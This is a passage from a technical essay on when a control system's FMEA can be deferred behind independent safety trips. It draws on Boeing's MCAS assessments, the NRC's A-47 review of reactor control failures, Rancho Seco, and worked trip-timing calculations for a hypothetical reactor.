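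On the Ethiopian flight, one sensor suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the other. The pilots discussed the cut-off switches and apparently used them. By then the aircraft was trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight data suggest that power to the stabiliser was back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again. These details come from *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued while both investigations were still open.

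The NTSB was most concerned about the alerts. On both accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and messages that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. None of this happened in Boeing's simulator tests, because the engineers had moved the stabiliser without simulating the cause. The board concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts could affect the pilots' response. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and develop better ways to check assumptions about pilots.

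Like a functional FMEA, Boeing's tests examined a wrong output regardless of its cause. That approach is sound only if the cause does not also weaken the protection. On these flights, one faulty sensor both activated MCAS and confused the pilots who were supposed to stop it, so it was a common-cause failure. The same could happen if the reactor relied on an operator instead of a trip, because the sensor that gives the controller a wrong reading also feeds the operator's display. A bounding analysis can also miss this kind of failure if it considers only the controller's output.

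### Whether an FMEA would have caught it

KNKT believes that an FMEA could have identified the dependence on a single sensor and shown how the crew would affect the outcome. There is a good case for this, because a row for "angle-of-attack sensor reads too high" would have listed the MCAS activation, the stick shaker and the disagreement messages together, and someone might then have asked how a pilot would deal with them all.

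But the designers already knew that MCAS used one sensor, and an analyst who trusted the pilots could have written "crew trims the aircraft" in the safeguard column and ended the analysis there. Boeing relied on the crew in a similar way in a separate study of multiple failures. Its engineers judged that losing one angle-of-attack sensor while the other gave a false reading could be catastrophic. They accepted the risk because they expected the crew to respond appropriately and calculated that the double failure would occur less than once in a billion flights, but MCAS could malfunction if only one of those sensors failed.

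A fault tree would have put a number on that single failure, but the wrong severity class would have made one sensor look good enough even in a careful calculation. KNKT estimates about one sensor failure per million hours on the MAX, based on very few hours of service. Boeing counted 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly from these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on all 737s, or about one in 10 million hours. Both rates easily meet the target for a major failure, but the KNKT estimate fails the target for a hazardous one, and the fleet-wide rate falls almost exactly on it.

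An FMEA would probably have helped only if it had led Boeing to test how pilots respond to the real fault. Boeing could have run that test without an FMEA, by simulating a false sensor reading in a simulator session.

### Boeing's account

Boeing maintained that it had followed the rules. It repeated the phrase "No process violation or non-compliance" in slides it presented seven weeks after the first crash. It said that it used the same assumptions about pilots on all its models and that these assumptions agreed with FAA guidance. It also said that it had briefed the FAA several times on the extension of MCAS to low speeds, and that updating the analysis would have changed nothing because the expected crew action was the same.

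KNKT agrees that the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines, but finds that they were wrong. It also disputes that the paperwork was in order. Boeing had told the FAA's flight-test staff about the larger movement but had not updated the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. Boeing conceded that the assessment did not reflect the certified design.

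Boeing's defence is partly right. Official guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond promptly and correctly, and it did not clearly require a test with all the alerts present. This makes the case more worrying for other users of severity screening, because a company could follow the guidance carefully and still assign the wrong severity class.

### The redesign

The later analysis covered MCAS as part of the whole trim system. According to FAA (2020), the agency's summary of its review before the MAX returned to service, Boeing and the FAA examined an integrated system safety analysis, which can combine a functional hazard assessment, an FMEA and fault trees. The review revealed a separate failure in the flight control computers that could also move the stabiliser. It was extremely unlikely, but the pilots would have had to respond quickly to survive it. Boeing added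 a monitor that detects and stops wrong stabiliser commands from the computers.

MCAS now uses both angle-of-attack sensors. In the version that Boeing described to KNKT, it does not activate if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column. Boeing also made the sensor disagreement warning work on every MAX. Previously, it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Pilots received new procedures and training, and the sensor's maker added a final check after repairs.

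The FAA also no longer allows safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system to depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This removes the assumption that had kept MCAS in the "major" class.

The original protection against an MCAS failure was a pilot, with no separate automatic safety layer. The case is therefore strong evidence about severity screening but much weaker evidence about controllers with independent protection. The reactor's high-temperature trip has its own sensor and works without anyone diagnosing the fault or choosing between several alarms.

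## The argument for deferring: protection that holds for any controller output

The reactor's high-temperature trip works the same way whether the controller has a drifting sensor, a software bug or a target temperature that an operator typed wrongly. The main argument for deferring a controller's FMEA generalises from this, and it has four premises:

1. The safety layer keeps the system safe for every output that the controller can physically produce, including several bad outputs at once.
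2. The safety layer acts before any harm occurs.
3. The safety layer is independent, so whatever makes the controller fail does not disable the protection too.
4. The controller does not call on the safety layer too often.

If all four are true, the cause of a bad output does not matter to safety. A component FMEA mostly shows which broken part would produce which bad output, so it would add little to safety, though it might still prevent some lost production.

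An accident at a computer-controlled chemical plant shows the appeal of this argument. *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995) describes how a reactor's gas valve opened without a command from the program or an operator. The waste gas vent line ruptured and noxious gas escaped. Investigators eventually found that a circuit card in the control system lacked one ground connection. The card used that connection as part of its address, so it responded to messages meant for a different card. The fault had been there for six years before a particular combination of plant conditions exposed it.

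Few analysts would have predicted that cause, but anyone could have listed the valve opening at the wrong time as a possible failure. A bounding analysis would have started from that failure and checked whether the vent line could handle the gas, so it could have found the weakness without any knowledge of circuit cards.

American nuclear reviewers reason similarly about ordinary plant controls. A draft revision of the control systems chapter in the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2015) has them confirm that the plant's accident analysis does not rely on any control system function, and that the failure of a control component or a supporting system, such as a power source, causes nothing worse than the upsets the analysis already covers. Older NRC instructions had reviewers compare the effects of such failures with the conditions the safety systems were designed for. Applicants still need to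 consider causes, because the draft calls for them to address and document failure modes such as software design errors.

### Every output, in every state of the plant

The reactor's controller sets two valves, one for feed and one for coolant, and each can be anywhere between fully shut and fully open. No fault can open the feed valve further than that, so the team can check the worst positions against the trip.

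The worst output can be an oscillation rather than a fixed position, as in IEC's coolant valve example. The harm also depends on how much unreacted feed is in the tank when the bad output arrives. HSE notes that engineers working out the worst case for a batch reactor typically consider cooling failure, loss of stirring, how fast reactants are added, and their temperature. The controller cannot stop the stirrer, but it could send a bad command while the stirrer is not working.

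Teams can easily miss combinations of outputs because they usually discuss one valve at a time. In the reactor, a temperature sensor that reads too low makes the controller cut the coolant and may also make it raise the feed. The NRC draft excludes multiple independent failures from the review, but this case would still be included because a single sensor causes both errors.

### Whether the trip acts in time

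A trip that works against one bad controller output can fail against two. In an illustrative example, the designers have set the trip at 180 °C, and damage to the vessel starts at 200 °C. The trip needs 90 seconds to sense the temperature and close the feed valve, including the time heat takes to pass through the metal sleeve around the sensor.

| | Coolant loss alone | Coolant loss with feed at maximum |
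|---|---|---|
| Heating rate | 2 °C per minute | 15 °C per minute |
| Time from 180 °C to 200 °C | 10 minutes | 80 seconds |
| Time the trip needs | 90 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Temperature when the feed valve has closed | 183 °C | 202.5 °C |

The trip easily handles the loss of coolant, but it is ten seconds too slow when the controller also opens the feed valve fully. A team that checked each output separately might miss this, because the heating rate becomes dangerous only when both valves are in the wrong position.

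The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes a steady heating rate, which a runaway would not have, and ignores the heat from unreacted material after the feed valve closes. Engineers often use a dynamic simulation for this reason. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining magazine PTQ, reports that many modern projects do so.

IEC 61511 defines *process safety time* as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. In another Kenexis podcast, Marszal points out that the trip cannot use much of this period, because it passes before the temperature reaches the trip point. Suppose that the reactor normally runs at 150 °C. With both valves wrong, it takes two minutes to reach the trip point of 180 °C and another 80 seconds to reach 200 °C, so the process safety time is 200 seconds. A trip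 that needs 90 seconds is ten seconds too slow, even though it takes less than half the process safety time. Marszal said in January 2025 that the IEC 61511 committee planned to replace the term in this requirement with "maximum equipment response time", which counts only from the trip point.

Most trips are faster than this one. Marszal's company usually starts by specifying ten seconds, with one second for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve. But valves close at roughly an inch per second, so a 30-inch valve needs about 30 seconds, and a temperature sensor inside a thick sleeve can add a good deal more time.

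Engineers disagree about how much margin to require. A common rule of thumb is that the safety function should respond in less than half the available time. Marszal rejects the rule and asks only that the function be faster than the process. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note for functional safety engineers, calls the rule somewhat arbitrary but explains that a margin allows for valves that stick and sensors that respond more slowly as dirt builds up. A trip that is fast enough when new may therefore become too slow.

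Dearden suggests allowing for 2% growth in response time per year on clean service, a figure he offers "for want of anything better". Suppose the reactor team buys a quicker valve and cuts the trip's response time to 70 seconds, ten seconds under the limit. With 2% compound growth, the response time would pass the 80-second limit during the seventh year and reach about 85 seconds after ten years. A team relying on the timing premise therefore has to measure the trip's speed during routine tests as well as check that the valve closes.

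The team could also lower the trip's setting. To satisfy the half-time rule with a 90-second response, there must be 180 seconds between the trip point and damage. The temperature would rise 45 °C in that time at 15 °C per minute, so the trip would have to act at 155 °C, only five degrees above normal operation. A trip set that low would probably shut the reactor down unnecessarily and often. A short delay before the trip acts can avoid some of these shutdowns. PTQ describes a refinery steam plant where simulation showed that a lower setting with a delay kept the plant safe and gave the control system time to recover from milder upsets. In the reactor, any such delay would use up part of the 180 seconds.

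### Limiting what the controller can do

It may be cheaper to reduce the harm the controller's worst output can do by putting a hard limit on the actuator, the valve or motor that carries out its commands. In the reactor, engineers could fit a plate with a small hole in the feed line, so that even a fully open valve passes only a moderate flow. If the plate keeps the heating rate below 6.7 °C per minute, the vessel takes at least three minutes to go from 180 °C to 200 °C, and the existing trip meets the half-time rule. However, every batch then takes longer to feed.

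A limit in the controller's own software is much weaker, since the fault that corrupts a command may also corrupt the limit. Programmers can change it later without touching any hardware. Boeing raised the MCAS limit after its first hazard assessment. A bounding analysis is valid only for the limit it was based on, so a team has to repeat it whenever the limit changes.

Hard limits do not reduce the number of combinations, which grows rapidly with each added valve. A controller with 20 valves that might each be stuck fully open or fully shut has about a million combinations of extreme positions. Checking them all is impractical, even by simulation, if each run takes a few minutes.

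Designers can reduce the number of combinations by splitting functions among separate controllers. If five controllers handle four valves each, and only one controller fails at a time, there are 16 combinations for each controller and 80 in total. In the reactor, one controller could handle the feed and another the coolant, each with its own temperature sensor. A sensor that read too low would then produce only one bad output, which the trip can handle. This reduction no longer holds if the controllers share a power supply or a network that can disable several at once.

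Separating control from protection does not achieve this by itself. According to the NRC, the control system of the BWRX-300, a nuclear reactor design, has three safety-classified segments and one non-safety segment. If one fault could affect the whole non-safety segment, an analyst would still have to consider all of that segment's functions going wrong together.

If combined outputs remain too fast for the trip, a team could argue that they are too rare to matter only by relying on the controller's reliability. The 10⁻⁵ floor would limit how much reliability the team could claim, and the team would also need evidence about causes, which is the work it had hoped to postpone.

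### Where the analysts' time should go

Besides the bounding argument, teams give several practical reasons for deferring an FMEA. The most common is that they have few analysts. Hours spent analyzing the controller's circuit cards are taken from analyzing the trip, where a fault matters more.

NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-81* (1997) supports this view. It describes five cases at four American nuclear plants in which the original FMEA had missed a single failure that could defeat a safety function. All five were in safety-related systems rather than ordinary controllers. The plants' owners found the problems by studying hypothetical accidents, so nobody was hurt, but independent design checks had also missed them.

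In the clearest case, at Arkansas Nuclear One in 1996, the safety systems started automatically when two out of four measurement channels tripped. The FMEA covered loss of power to the channels and correctly showed that a channel designed to trip on a *falling* measurement would trip, because a dead signal looks like a low reading. It omitted the channels designed to trip on a *rising* measurement, which would not trip without power. The same mistake would be easy to make with the reactor's high-temperature trip. If the sensor's signal drops to zero when the power fails, the tank appears to be cold and the trip does not activate.

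The error had practical consequences because the FMEA had partly justified a permission the plant received in 1995 to leave one channel switched off until the next cold shutdown, instead of for at most 48 hours. With a channel off, the loss of outside power and one battery-backed supply would have stopped several safety systems from starting automatically, including the emergency water supply to the steam generators.

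Two other cases, at Crystal River and Three Mile Island, are directly relevant to the independence premise. Each plant appeared to have two independent sets of emergency equipment, with three measurement channels, but somebody traced the power supplies and found that two of the channels shared one. If that supply failed during an accident, the first set would not work properly. The operators also could not override the automatic start signal to the second set, so they could not adjust its valves and pumps as the accident required.

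These cases are a good reason to spend scarce hours on the safety layer first. They also make it harder to assume that the safety layer works, since trained analysts had examined these systems and still got them wrong. HSE's *Control systems* counts everything a safety function needs, including utilities, as part of the safety system. A team that defers the controller's FMEA to save time should therefore put some of that time into the trip's power supply, sensor and valve. If the team just cuts those hours, it can't justify the deferral by saying that the safety layer comes first.

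Bounding the outputs also takes time, because someone has to find the worst combinations, model the process and test how fast the trip is. This is probably quicker than a component FMEA for a controller with two valves, but it may not be for one with 20.

### Software with too many ways to fail

Another practical argument for deferring is that FMEA yields little on complex software. Brazendale, who worked for HSE, wrote that the failure modes of computer-based systems are "complex, very large in number, and not always predictable". The draft of IEC 61508 he describes lists microprocessors among components that lack predictable failure modes and good failure data. An accurate FMEA row for a processor might therefore give the failure mode as "any output, at any time", which a bounding analysis already assumes.

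This is a strong argument against a part-by-part study of the processor, but the team still has to address the software. The NRC draft calls for developing control system software through a structured process similar to the one for safety software, scaled down because less depends on it, to limit control failures that trigger the safety systems. Unpredictable software also makes the fourth premise harder to support, because a team that cannot predict how its controller will fail has trouble estimating how often it will fail.

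The UK regulator's study of 34 incidents involving control systems suggests where analysis of such systems would do the most good. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) left the incident analysis unchanged from the first edition of 1995, and HSE describes the lesson of its case studies as "obvious defects could have been prevented". Brazendale gives the breakdown by primary cause:

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
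|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44.1% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20.6% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 14.7% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 14.7% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 5.9% | 2 |

In some of the specification cases, the engineers had not analysed the hazards of the equipment well enough. In others, nobody had assessed what a critical failure mode of the control system meant for the specification. A component FMEA after detailed design would have come late for such errors and might have missed them, because every part can work as specified when the specification is wrong. A functional analysis at the start would have been much more likely to find them. The study is therefore better evidence for doing a coarse analysis early than for doing a detailed one.

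The evidence is limited in either case. Brazendale says the sample is too small for statistically significant results, though he adds that other studies also trace most software faults to specification. The sample consists of incidents, so it can't show how often a safety layer turned a controller fault into a harmless shutdown. Many of the controllers may also have had no separate protection behind them. FM Link's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) presents the study as a guide for managers of safety-related control systems, and the 12 incidents it covers in detail include fatal crushing, amputation and a microwave injury. The bounding argument doesn't apply where the controller itself keeps a worker's hands out of a machine.

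### A design that keeps changing

Teams also postpone an FMEA because the design is not finished. This is a fair reason to delay the component FMEA, but not the list of wrong outputs, which hardly depends on the brand of controller. *RIL-1101* (2014), a draft report on hazard analysis for nuclear plants, describes an approach that engineers can first apply to an early functional concept and repeat as the design develops.

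Waiting for the design to settle also assumes that it will settle. In seven of the 34 British incidents, the primary cause was a change made after the plant or machine had gone into service. Such a change can undermine a bounding analysis even when nobody changes the controller. If the reactor's owners switch to a recipe that releases twice as much heat, the 80 seconds shrink even though the controller, the trip and both valves are unchanged.

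## The US nuclear review of non-safety control systems

In the 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tested the bounding argument on working power plants. Regulators had licensed the plants on the understanding that the safety systems could handle any failure of the ordinary controls, but had only audited those controls. A review called Unresolved Safety Issue A-47 examined the controls in depth and concluded in 1989 that the safety systems could handle most control failures. The NRC then asked plants to add or improve protection against a few failures that the safety systems might not handle.

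Most of the exceptions involved water levels. The plants were light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away from the nuclear fuel. In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils in the reactor vessel and the steam drives a turbine. In a pressurised-water reactor, the water stays liquid and passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. In both types, pumps send in *feedwater* to replace the steam. If they send too little, the vessel or steam generator eventually boils dry and the fuel can overheat. If they send too much, water spills into the main steam pipes.

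### What licensing had assumed

By the early 1970s, American nuclear regulators and the industry had agreed to treat protection separately from control so that they could concentrate their limited resources on protection. The reasoning appears in a staff summary that Ashe (1981) attached to *Control System Failures That Could Cause or Exacerbate Nuclear Power Plant Accidents*, an internal NRC memorandum. Plant owners analysed a fixed list of upsets and accidents under pessimistic assumptions. The list included some control failures, such as a fault that supplied too much feedwater. The analysis generally ignored any help that a working controller would have provided in an accident.

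The analysis did not allow for controllers that made an accident worse. For a loss of coolant flow through the core, analysts assumed that the controls on the nuclear reaction either worked properly or did nothing, whichever was worse. They did not consider a controller that raised the power by withdrawing the control rods during the loss of flow.

Considering independent faults one at a time was reasonable, because two are unlikely to coincide. But a single event, such as the loss of a power supply, can make several controllers act wrongly together, and the staff acknowledged that they had not systematically checked for such events. They nevertheless judged the risk too small to need immediate correction.

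The licensing staff also had no plans to adopt two proposals from that time: running plants at reduced power until somebody had reviewed their controls, and performing an FMEA on each vendor's control system. Ashe, who worked in a different NRC office, doubted that a general FMEA for each vendor would be worth much. Control disturbances usually begin in the sensors, valve controllers and power supplies around the central control units, which differ from plant to plant. He thought it would be more useful to analyse those surrounding parts at each plant and treat the central units as a black box. He also warned that control and protection were never completely separate in real plants, and that nobody had properly defined the "hidden influences" between them.

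According to NRC letters to Congress, A-47 became an unresolved safety issue with the agency's 1980 annual report. The main concerns from the start were overfilling and overcooling. Overcooling was a concern because radiation makes a reactor vessel brittle, and sudden cooling under pressure could crack it. Hanauer's plan called for a draft report by January 1984, but the draft did not appear until April 1988.

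### How the review worked

The draft, by Szukiewicz, *Evaluation of Safety Implications of Control Systems in LWR Nuclear Power Plants*, describes the method in detail. The final version, NRC's *Evaluation of safety implications of control systems in LWR nuclear power plants*, followed in June 1989 with the staff's responses to public comments. The work went roughly in this order:

1. The NRC chose one plant from each of the four American reactor vendors: Browns Ferry (General Electric), H. B. Robinson (Westinghouse), Oconee 1 (Babcock & Wilcox) and Calvert Cliffs 1 (Combustion Engineering). It wanted good design records, and it expected weaknesses to show up more readily in older plants.
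2. The reviewers listed the events that concerned them. These included water reaching the main steam pipes, cooling faster than 100 °F (56 °C) per hour, and any result worse than the plant's accident analysis.
3. Two national laboratories did a system-level FMEA of all the major systems, including the supplies of air and electricity. They dropped the systems that could not contribute to any of the listed events.
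4. The laboratories simulated the remaining failures on computer models of each plant, singly and in combination.
5. They searched operating records from 1969 to early 1985 for control failures that had really happened.
6. For the sequences that met the screening criteria, analysts looked for component failures that could cause them and estimated how often they would occur. A third laboratory calculated the contribution of these sequences to risk.

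The review therefore studied components in detail last, and only for the sequences that remained after the earlier steps. This is much like postponing a component FMEA until a functional FMEA has shown where it is needed.

The laboratories could not simulate every combination of failures, so they picked those likely to have the largest effect, including some that were highly unlikely. If the plant withstood a severe combination, they dropped the milder ones; otherwise, they checked whether the severe combination could really occur. For the General Electric and Westinghouse plants, they also included some failures of the safety systems. The method saves much work, but it depends on engineers recognising the worst combination, and Szukiewicz acknowledges how much the selection relied on their judgement.

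### What the reviewers found

The accident analysis covered most of the control failures, and the safety systems dealt with them. At the four plants, the laboratories found 18 potentially significant sequences that the analysis did not cover adequately. The frequencies in the table are for the most likely overfill sequence at each plant and account for the chance that the operators fail to stop it.

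| Reference plant | Potentially significant sequences | Time until overfilling starts | Estimated overfill frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry | Three overfill, two of which could also overcool the vessel | 20 to 300 seconds | Once in 290 years |
| H. B. Robinson | Two overfill, two overcooling, two overpressure, two that worsen a radioactive release | 20 to 205 seconds | Once in 10,000 years |
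| Oconee 1 | One overfill, two core overheating | About 3 minutes | Once in 170 years |
| Calvert Cliffs 1 | Two overfill, one core overheating, one overcooling | About 2 minutes | Once in 110 years |

NRC's *Request for Action Related to Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-47* (1989), the letter that announced the remedies to plant owners, explains that analysts had normally not studied overfilling in their accident analyses. Overfilling can put water in a steam pipe, adding weight that the pipe's supports may not withstand in an earthquake. Pockets of steam can collapse and send a shock through the pipe, and safety valves may stick open after passing water. In the worst case, a steam pipe and the tubes in a steam generator could both break. A controller that causes all of this could pass a bounding analysis that checks only for core damage.

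At H. B. Robinson, the overfill protection could contribute to an overfill even when it worked as designed. If the main feedwater controller sent too much water to a steam generator at very low power, a high-level trip would stop the main feedwater pumps. That would automatically start the auxiliary feedwater pumps, which had no automatic high-level cut-off and would keep filling the steam generator until an operator intervened.

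The analysts assumed that operators would fail to stop a rapid overfill about half the time at Browns Ferry and 70% of the time at Oconee. They were more optimistic about Calvert Cliffs, where they assumed one failure in ten. The Browns Ferry and Oconee assumptions are much more cautious than Boeing's expectation that pilots would correct MCAS within seconds.

### The two problems at Oconee

Oconee had an automatic trip that stopped the main feedwater pumps when the water in a steam generator rose too high. It used two level sensors and acted only if both showed a high level. Designers often choose this arrangement to prevent one faulty sensor from shutting down the plant. But one sensor stuck at a low reading then disables the trip.

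Szukiewicz lists several other single failures in the same system that could disable it, including failures of a relay, a valve and various signal-processing modules. Any of them could go unnoticed for a long time, because the trip does not act while the level is normal. If a feedwater valve then failed open, the steam generator would start to overfill in about three minutes. This requires two failures, but the first could already be present when the second happens.

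The other problem concerned Oconee's integrated control system, which controlled the feedwater and other parts of the plant. It had separate power supplies for automatic and manual control. Loss of the manual supply would slow the main feedwater pumps to their minimum speed, too slow to replace the water boiling off, and the steam generators would boil dry. The operators would have about 30 minutes to restore the feedwater, or 60 minutes to start injecting water into the reactor at high pressure.

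Oconee would probably have been safer if the pumps had stopped completely, because a complete stop automatically starts the auxiliary pumps at many plants. All the other Babcock & Wilcox plants also started their auxiliary pumps when the level was low, so they were protected whether the flow stopped or only fell. A functional FMEA with one row for "no feedwater" might have missed this problem, since the dangerous output was a small but steady flow.

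Losing the supply for automatic control was less obvious at first, because the controls would switch to manual without disturbing the plant. If something else then upset the plant and tripped the reactor, the pumps would deliver too much water unless an operator cut the flow. The danger was that the operator would cut the flow and then fail to restore it.

The estimated frequency of core overheating after a loss of manual power is 9 in a million per year. The power failure itself is estimated to occur about once in 330 years. The overheating estimate is more than 300 times lower entirely because it assumes that operators fail to restore feedwater only 30% of the time and then fail to start high-pressure injection only 1% of the time.

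Multiplying the two probabilities gives a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 for the crew. The British regulator considers 1 in 100 the best that an alarm and an operator might achieve, even with exceptional care. The Oconee crew would have had longer to act than many operators do, and the estimate's 1% may already allow for a crew that has missed its first chance. If it does not, the estimate is probably too optimistic, because whatever confused the crew in the first half-hour could still confuse them in the second.

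### The remedies of 1989

The NRC's Generic Letter 89-19 went to every owner of a light-water reactor on 20 September 1989. NRC staff asked for these changes:

- Every plant should have automatic protection against overfilling, test it periodically, and keep it available whenever the reactor produces power.
- Certain Babcock & Wilcox plants should start the auxiliary feedwater automatically when a steam generator runs low, or find another way to prevent it from drying out when the control system loses power.
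- Certain Combustion Engineering plants should reassess their emergency procedures and operator training for small leaks of reactor coolant.
- Owners of boiling-water reactors should check that their crews can stop an overfill by a different set of pumps when the reactor is at low pressure.

Owners had 180 days to reply under oath and could decline to make the changes if they justified their decision. The NRC told Congress that the actions would apply to only a limited number of plants because many already had suitable protection.

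The remedies mostly strengthened the protection rather than the controllers. Under the letter's guidance for General Electric and Westinghouse plants, the overfill trip should not share a power source or cabinet with the feedwater controller, and a fire should be unlikely to damage the cables of both. A shared failure was acceptable if it would still stop the feedwater pumps.

The NRC allowed a boiling-water reactor with no automatic protection to meet the recommendation with a single level sensor and ordinary commercial equipment, rather than the most reliable equipment. Szukiewicz had estimated that overfilling was about 15 times more likely at the three plants without any automatic trip, but that the kind of trip made no significant difference. These three plants actually had a better record than the others, which he attributes to the operators' role in controlling the feedwater. Three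 plants are too few to show that an automatic trip is unnecessary, but their record suggests that the calculation was incomplete.

The NRC (1994) accepted a cost-benefit argument from the owners of boiling-water reactors and concluded that upgrading existing automatic overfill protection just to achieve more separation was not warranted.

### What the review took for granted

A-47's reassuring result depends on several assumptions that the reviewers made to keep the work manageable. The most important is that no control failure would disable both sets of redundant safety equipment at once. This is the independence premise of the bounding argument. The reviewers therefore tested whether the safety systems would protect the plant if they worked, and mostly assumed that a control failure would leave them working.

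Szukiewicz gives three reasons for this assumption: NRC rules required separation, NRC staff had audited for it, and the search of operating records had found no failure that disabled both sets. But A-47 existed partly because the NRC was unsure that its audits of the controls were thorough enough. The record search also covered less operating time than its overall dates suggest. For Westinghouse plants, it covered six plants over three years, or at most 18 plant-years, so it would probably miss a failure that happens once a century at each plant.

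A companion issue, A-17, examined interactions between systems more broadly. The NRC closed it in the same month it sent out the A-47 remedies. *Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-17* (1989), the closing letter, passed on general lessons to plant owners. The shared power supplies that engineers later discovered at Crystal River and Three Mile Island were inside the safety systems, so they do not directly contradict A-47's assumption about control failures, but they show that a shared part could go undetected despite required separation and audits.

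Leaving out maintenance and modifications is also hard to defend, because in the review's own evidence, maintenance and testing problems were the most frequent reason the protection systems had to act at Combustion Engineering plants. The reviewers also excluded control failures that occur while equipment is out of service for testing or repair. A safety system may have less redundancy at such times, and workers may cause control faults while testing.

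Szukiewicz included the chance that operators would fail to respond in time, but did not study operator mistakes that start an upset or make it worse. The reviewers also checked that operators could complete written procedures in the time available and that the control room had enough alarms and indications.

The review also excluded earthquakes, floods, fires and sabotage, partly because other NRC programmes covered some of them. This matters less for the controllers than for protection, because the laboratories simulated combined failures whatever their cause. A fire that opens two valves has much the same effect on the water level as a power failure that opens them, but the fire might also affect the trip.

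The NRC then extended the results from four plants to the rest by comparing their equipment and proportions. This worked fairly well for physical behaviour, such as how quickly a steam generator fills. It was weaker for electrical faults, because power supplies varied even among plants from the same vendor. About half of the Babcock & Wilcox plants, including Rancho Seco in California, had a newer version of the integrated control system than Oconee, with a different power arrangement. The reviewers did not compare the two versions in depth.

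### Rancho Seco

On 26 December 1985, Rancho Seco was running at 76% power when a power-supply monitor failed. According to the NRC's *Precursor Description Sheet*, the monitor opened two switches and cut off the direct-current supply to the integrated control system. That system had no safety classification.

The main feedwater pumps slowed to minimum speed, according to *Description and Resolution of Issues Regarding the December 26 1985 Reactor Trip*, and the reactor overheated for lack of feedwater. It shut down automatically when its pressure rose too high. The same power failure then made the reactor cool rapidly and caused one of its steam generators to overfill. Valves had moved half open, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Operators Not Ready*, and with the control system out, operators could not control the pumps and valves that supplied cold water and released steam.

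The safety systems shut down the reactor and then started emergency equipment when the pressure fell too low, but neither automatic action could close a steam valve that the control system had left half open. That left the operators to stop the overcooling, and the fault had also taken away many of their normal controls. The overcooling continued until the control system's power came back after 26 minutes, according to the NRC's investigation report, *Loss of integrated control system power and overcooling transient at Rancho Seco*.

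The plant had already had a similar event in March 1978, when a dropped light bulb cut power to many of its instruments. The control system responded to their false signals by closing the feedwater valves, and severe overcooling followed. An NRC analysis found that the event could have damaged the core without any further equipment failures if it had gone slightly differently. According to the analysis, various orders and bulletins had since corrected that particular weakness.

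In November 1979, the NRC issued Bulletin 79-27, which required plant owners to make sure that operators could still bring the reactor to a cold, safe state after losing any single power source for instruments and controls. Three months earlier, Babcock & Wilcox had completed BAW-1564, which combined an FMEA of its integrated control system with a review of operating experience. The report recommended several improvements to the controls, and the NRC asked plant owners what they would do about them. By May 1981, the NRC was only beginning to arrange meetings with the owners to discuss their answers in depth.

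The vendor had done the Rancho Seco FMEA more than six years before the accident, so the analysis had not been deferred. After the accident, the NRC asked the owners to reconsider BAW-1564 and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's concerns about it, and to re-evaluate their response to the bulletin. Szukiewicz reports that the NRC concluded its staff could have done more to examine the original responses from Babcock & Wilcox plants.

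The accident also supports Ashe's doubts about general analyses. It began in a power supply, one of the surrounding parts he had considered most likely to cause trouble. Two unusual design details made it worse. The NRC later found that Rancho Seco was the only plant where loss of power opened the valves that release steam to the atmosphere, and one of only two, the other in Arkansas, where it opened the valves that send steam past the turbine. An FMEA for the vendor's whole range of plants could easily have missed both details.

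Oak Ridge published an FMEA of the power circuits for Oconee's control and instrument systems in October 1985, two months before the accident. Even a careful study of Oconee could not have shown what Rancho Seco's valves would do. A team that relies on a vendor's FMEA therefore needs to check it against the plant's own power supplies and the positions its valves take when they lose power.

The NRC kept the follow-up to Rancho Seco separate from A-47. The owners' group and other NRC programmes were responsible for reducing the number of upsets caused by the Babcock & Wilcox control system, so A-47's favourable conclusion in 1989 did not cover that problem.

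### From shared power to shared computers

The NRC also asked individual applicants what would happen if several controllers lost power together. The *Common Power/Control Systems Failures Evaluation Report for the Hope Creek Generating Station*, or Hope Creek evaluation, answers that question for a plant in New Jersey. It lists the equipment on each power circuit, eliminates items under stated criteria, and compares the effect of losing the circuit with the plant's accident analysis. This is a manageable way to find combined failures, because the wiring determines which controllers would lose power together.

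The NRC's 2015 draft guidance for reviewing control systems keeps much of this approach. It now has to cover digital equipment and includes requirements for software, but its check on failed control components and their supporting systems is almost the same as the one the licensing staff had drawn up by 1981.

In 1981, Ashe doubted that reviewers could do much with this check, because it requires detailed knowledge of the computer codes behind the accident analysis. He also doubted that they could do much with a related check, on control failures that an accident might cause, because it requires detailed knowledge of each plant's layout. The applicant is better placed to work out which controllers could fail together, since it knows which functions share a processor, a network or a power supply. For the BWRX-300, the applicant would need to show either that a fault stays within part of the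 non-safety segment or that the plant can withstand the failure of the whole segment.

Shared computers are harder to analyse than shared power circuits. When a circuit loses power, each valve on it usually moves to a known position or stays where it is, so the analyst can work out one combined result. A faulty processor might freeze some commands, send others to their limits and leave the rest looking normal. The analyst therefore has to check loss of power and also find the worst combination of commands the processor could send.

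## Demand rates and shared parts

Engineers can quantify two premises of the argument for deferral: that the controller seldom places demands on the safety layer, and that no single fault disables both. For the reactor, they need to know how often the trip has to act, how often it fails unnoticed, and how often it is tested.

### From demands to accidents

Let D be the demand rate, λ the rate at which the trip develops unnoticed dangerous faults, and T the time between tests. The hazard rate, H, is the number of accidents per year. The calculation assumes that only a test or a demand reveals a failed trip. If a test finds the fault, someone repairs it, but if a demand comes first, the reactor overheats.

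The derivation follows the trip through one test interval:

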